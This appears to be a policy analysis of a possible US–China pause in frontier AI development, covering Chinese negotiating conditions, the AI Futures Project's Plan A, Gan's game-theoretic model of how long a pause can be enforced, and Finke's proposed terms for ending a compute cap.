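Bessent's first reason is a prediction about China, and American negotiators could test it by making an offer. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, notes that Chinese cooperation might change his mind, or might show that the United States would refuse anyway. His second reason is harder to negotiate over, because if he is right that falling behind would be decisive, the United States could not make up for a broken pause by retaliating later.

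China has not offered a pause either. In September its foreign ministry objected to American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

A post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers took as China's terms for the September talks, set two conditions. The two countries would have to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The post, which attacked Anthropic by name, also said the United States would have to prove that any rules applied equally to its own companies, for example by investigating them and having outsiders audit them.

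The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already done most of what the second condition requires. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and from January 2028 an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models. But these are actions by individual states, and China was asking about rules that the federal government would enforce.

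The first condition matters more for a freeze. American officials present their limits on chip sales as a security measure, while China sees them as an attempt to hold back its development. If the two sides cannot agree which existing measures concern security, they will struggle to write a freeze that covers only security.

China may still have reasons to want a slowdown. The think tank suggests that the Communist Party fears an uncontrollable model from a rushed American laboratory more than one from Chinese companies, which it believes it can manage. That would give China a reason to want American laboratories to slow down, but not necessarily to slow its own companies.

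### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause before it has a deal with China. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States cannot do it alone. A pause on AI research and development would allow more time and show China that the United States was serious. The two countries would then negotiate a long slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

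*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes Plan A, the deal the group recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement in 2029, continue developing AI under joint rules until it matches top human experts in 2035, and then pause for five years. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the two countries would set up the joint rules:

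1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, telling factories to sell only to licensed customers.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use.
3. They move the chips to data centres that the other side can audit.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it for both countries at the same time.

The group estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It thinks a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the remaining 1.5%. The 98.5% figure looks optimistic beside Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, which would leave about 5% of chips unaccounted for.

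Plan A's supporters do not expect the deal to be permanent. Astral Codex Ten points out that American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons lasted decades but expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms will also make training easier to hide, as they would under a compute cap. The plan therefore needs to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

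If the United States paused before negotiating, it would depart from most trade practice. The Uruguay Round standstill bound every participant from the day the talks opened, and in the tariff truces the United States and China each held something back to bargain with later. If the United States had already stopped training, it could still threaten to resume, but China would gain from every month of talks. Uruguay Round negotiators needed four months just to agree on how to monitor their promises, so it matters how long the United States, as the leader, could safely wait.

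### How a pause runs out of time

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower six months behind it. The follower makes progress by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by copying published methods. The further behind it is, the more there is to learn.

Let G be the gap between the two countries, a the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and k the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower closes the gap at a speed of a + kG. In the simplest version, where a and k stay constant, it catches up after

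**ln(1 + kG/a) / k months.**

Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and learning closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts at 16.6 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it stayed constant. But learning adds less as the gap shrinks, so the follower slows to 10 points a month at the halfway point and to little more than 3.4 near the end. The formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months, twice the original lead.

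Gan's full model also lets research speed up as AI and computing power improve. It is calibrated to give the same result, that a leader could pause alone for 12 months before the follower passed it. On these figures, which Gan took largely from the AI Futures Project's own work, the group would have at most a year to negotiate a deal after an American pause.

In a mutual pause, both countries stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. The capability gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which means it quadruples every year. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so that speed doubles every year. If the country that is behind started cheating two years into the pause, it could close the gap in 5.7 months.

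The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. The time it has to do this shrinks as the pause goes on, even if nobody cheats. Gan gives an example of an inspection standard that works at first and later fails. If the follower starts a secret programme 12 months into the pause, it catches up 8.6 months later. Inspectors who find the programme after ten months have met a standard that requires detection within a year, but the follower has already caught up.

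The pause also has to be worth keeping for both countries. Gan gives each country these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause, before the cost of monitoring | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

The payoffs rank in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma at the start of the trade examples, but they include the chance of a catastrophe. For example, Gan values survival at 1 and control over the most powerful AI at a further 4, which the two countries split equally if both pause. A pause carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and lowers each country's payoff by 0.2, so each expects 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the risk rises to 40% and the deduction to 0.8, which leaves each country with 1.0.

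If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let p be the chance of that happening. Cheating does not pay as long as

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

so p must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. With a 12-month window, inspectors can reach that figure if they have a 3.1% chance of finding a secret programme each month. As the window shrinks, they need a better chance each month, which costs more.

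Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, and will not spend more than that on monitoring. The next table shows the first two years of Gan's example.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monthly chance of detection needed | Cost of monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.1% | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7% | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | 1.20 |
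| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.2% | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.5% | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating but would rather race than bear the cost of deterring it.

### What would lengthen or shorten the pause

The end date moves a great deal when Gan changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Last month when cooperation is supportable |
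|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes a pause less dangerous. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the remaining risk by about a third, which raises the payoff of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. The higher payoff makes cheating less tempting, and each country will pay more for monitoring. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, so the benefit shrinks if that adds much to their costs.

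The figure for cheaper monitoring depends partly on the planned length of the pause, which Gan sets at 36 months. After month 31.8, a country that cheated could not catch up before the pause ended on schedule, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, it is too expensive even on the first day.

The five-year pause in Plan A would run far past any of these dates. However, the dates assume that compute keeps growing. If both governments stopped adding chips during the pause, and could confirm that neither had a secret supply, the follower's catch-up time would stay close to 12 months. Plan A would at least give them a way to do this, through joint control over new chips. Better algorithms could still shorten the catch-up time, and both countries would have to give up the commercial use of the chips they did not make.

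Deterrence in the model might also leave more risk than a government would accept. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. To catch 90% of secret programmes within the first year, a leader would need about six times as much monitoring. By Gan's formula, that monitoring would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. The dates in the table are therefore too late for a government that wants protection against a rival it expects to cheat.

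### Which numbers are assumed

Gan did not use data to estimate the game's payoffs, monitoring cost or risks. The six-month gap, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month race to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the growth rate of compute is also an assumption. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

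The model also fixes the leader's window at 12 months, which assumes that extra compute helps only a cheating follower. If the leader could also cheat faster as its compute grew, and 12 months of secret progress at full speed would be decisive, cooperation would end at month 12.4.

The result depends even more on how dangerous a race would be. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, double the figure in the game. A leader facing that risk would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breach, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk were 28%, a pause would be worth less and cooperation would last only until month 0.1.

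The benefit of a pause is just as uncertain. Gan finds that a two-year mutual pause cuts the risk of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, but the risk is 79% if the second country carries on and may cause a catastrophe of its own.

Gan's reason for putting a time limit on a pause is more convincing than the specific dates. Gan varies the countries' compute, capabilities and stakes, and in every case where they have a response window at the start, it is shorter after two years. The model leaves out some things that could help a pause last, such as repeated renewals, which give each country more to lose by cheating. Other omissions make a pause look easier than it would be. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and showing them a data centre costs only money, although Coe and Vaynman argued that the loss of security from inspection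 is the main obstacle to arms control.

### Why a tariff is easier to answer

None of the tariffs in the four trade cases decided who would win, and even a country that discovered a hidden tariff late could still retaliate with its own. An AI breach might remove that option. For example, a country with a large enough lead could break into its rival's computer systems and disable its military before the rival caught up. But nobody knows how large the lead would have to be, and Gan's model does not answer that question. The model assumes that a frozen leader loses decisively if the follower overtakes it. In the simulation, however, a leader that waits out the whole 36 months still reaches the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability.

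A secret Chinese advance would be much more like a hidden tariff than Bessent suggests if only the final result matters. But if even a short lead could be used to win a war, the response window is what matters. How long a pause could last therefore depends largely on the size of the leader's research advantage and on what a temporary lead could be used for.

Governments can also punish a breach of an AI agreement with measures outside AI. Wu notes that China imposed its rare-earth controls in response to American tariffs. Either government could likewise use trade restrictions to punish a secret training run. In Gan's game, suppose trade sanctions reduced the payoff of a country caught cheating by 0.5, on top of the race it would face. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 32% to 26%, and the critical window would shrink from 6.9 months to 5.4. On Gan's other assumptions,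 cooperation would last until about month 25, roughly as long as with matched safety research.

That benefit would be smaller if trade sanctions also hurt the country imposing them, as they did in 2025. The threat of sanctions would weaken over time as both countries try to reduce their dependence on each other. Sanctions would also do little to deter a government that thought it was about to win outright.

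### The follower's objection

A freeze assures the leader that its lead will last, which ordinary competition does not. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he doubted the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to talk because it is ahead, and that a pause would keep it ahead.

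Uruguay made a similar objection to a trade standstill that left other countries' illegal barriers in place. The objection is stronger for AI in one respect, because accepting second place may mean having to trust a rival's intentions for as long as the freeze lasts, whereas a country with fewer trade barriers can still prosper.

In Gan's main example, each country expects half the control over the most powerful AI, and cooperation ends at month 18.9. If the leader expects 55%, the follower gains less from a pause and cooperation ends at month 10.8. At 60%, it ends at month 2.9. If the follower expects 55% instead, cooperation lasts until month 25.7. Fearon's finding that lopsided agreements are harder to sustain applies here too.

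The AI Futures Project has a different answer. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would welcome Plan A because it is losing the race, and an "enforced tie" would be an improvement. But a pause produces a tie only if the terms let the follower catch up first. There are three versions:

- Each country stops at its own current level, which preserves the leader's advantage.
- Both accept a ceiling at the leader's level, which lets the follower close the gap.
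- Both accept a ceiling that rises on an agreed schedule, with the resulting models available to everyone, as in Plan A.

China has more reason to accept the second or third version, and the United States has more reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues would set the same low cap for both countries but let the leading country keep its better models.

Chips make the bargain harder. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent called "second tier". Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while their country develops its own chips. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind.

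Under a pause combined with these restrictions, China would have to accept both a lower level of AI and a smaller supply of chips. The United States could relax the restrictions in return for a pause, much as the two governments are exchanging tariff cuts of equal value through the Board of Trade. But relaxing them would shorten the response window. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. No pause would then be supportable at the original cost of monitoring, though one could at least begin if monitoring cost half as much.

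The American chip restrictions work in the opposite direction. Gan estimates that cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would add 1.5 months to its catch-up time, while halving what it learns from the leader would add 2.9 months. These measures would give the leader more time to respond to a breach, but they would also give the follower more reason to reject the freeze. Cheaper monitoring eases both problems because it lets countries that are more evenly matched reach an agreement.

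### How a pause should end

A trade standstill usually ends when negotiators finish or governments stop renewing it. An AI pause needs a way to decide when development has become safe enough to resume. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examined eight sets of international agreements on weapons and the environment, including START and the Paris climate agreement. None specified the conditions that would show the agreement had achieved its purpose and could end. Their terms for ending mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

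Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have accepted a cap on training compute, while some countries with weaker AI industries remain outside. The signatories cannot switch off each other's chips, so the main penalty for a breach is damage to a country's reputation. The recommended agreement would work as follows:

1. The cap would apply for five years.
2. During that time, a new international organisation would propose conditions for raising it. They would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
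3. The signatories would have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end.
4. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

A pause could last for a fixed period. An end date is easy to verify and has many precedents. The last American–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, New START, had a ten-year term, and the two countries extended it by five years just before it would have expired in February 2021. But Finke warns that AI developers who expect a cap to end will use the time to prepare. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Few people would expect that pace to last that long, but even a much smaller increase would let developers start very large training runs the day after the cap ended.

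The G20 leaders avoided such a rush for years by renewing their pledge before it expired. In Finke's version, either the United States or China could end the cap by refusing both the new conditions and the extension, as Brazil helped to end the moratorium on digital duties by holding out for a shorter term. A country could also demand an unrelated concession in return for its consent. In October 2025 Bessent offered China a longer tariff truce if it dropped its planned rare-earth controls, as Bloomberg's *Bessent Floats Longer-Term China Truce After Rare Earths Gambit* (2025) reports.

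A cap that continued until the parties agreed to end it would remove this threat, but fewer governments would sign it. Finke gives a lot of weight to governments' freedom to leave, since their views of AI may change quickly. Short automatic extensions would be a compromise, and could have kept the moratorium in force.

Finke leaves the conditions for raising the cap to be set later by a new body, because nobody yet knows how to write good ones. For example, one company paid testers to spend 3,000 hours in total trying to make its system produce harmful answers. No tester succeeded in all ten test cases, but several people did within five days after the company opened the challenge to the public. A treaty that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have raised the cap too soon.

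The idea comes from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which countries promised to study the problem before they agreed on limits. Finke would put the limits in place first, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

Leaving the details until later is risky. The Uruguay Round's dispute over surveillance showed this, and governments had much less at stake there than they would in deciding when to resume AI development. The leading country might want strict conditions that kept its advantage, while a country that thought the risks were exaggerated might block any conditions and wait for the cap to expire. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide if unanimity looked unlikely. That would stop a small country from blocking a decision, but the United States and China would probably insist on being in the group.

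The new body would also need access to the relevant research. The WTO's staff could not keep reporting on subsidies when too few governments supplied information, and an AI organisation would have the same problem if companies kept their safety results secret.

Finke would let signatories withdraw at four months' notice. He bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so signatories could resume before they lost their lead. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave the clause out. Countries have used similar clauses in disputed ways. When North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, many other members refused to recognise its exit.

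Four months' notice would be long by the standards of the tariff truces. In May 2019, Trump announced a tariff increase five days before it took effect. Four months would also give the other side enough time to restart in Gan's example, if the departing country kept to the cap until the notice ran out. If the departing country had already been training in secret for several months, it could overtake its rival before then.

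Bagwell and Staiger's work on trade suggests that an exit should be open and temporary, and should burden the country that uses it. Finke's clause is open, because a departing country has to give notice and explain itself. It is not temporary, since the country may never return, and having to explain itself is only a small burden. Governments could make a false exit harder by requiring inspectors to stay in the departing country's data centres for the full four months. The other countries would then know whether it had already resumed training, so they would not have to resume their own just in case.
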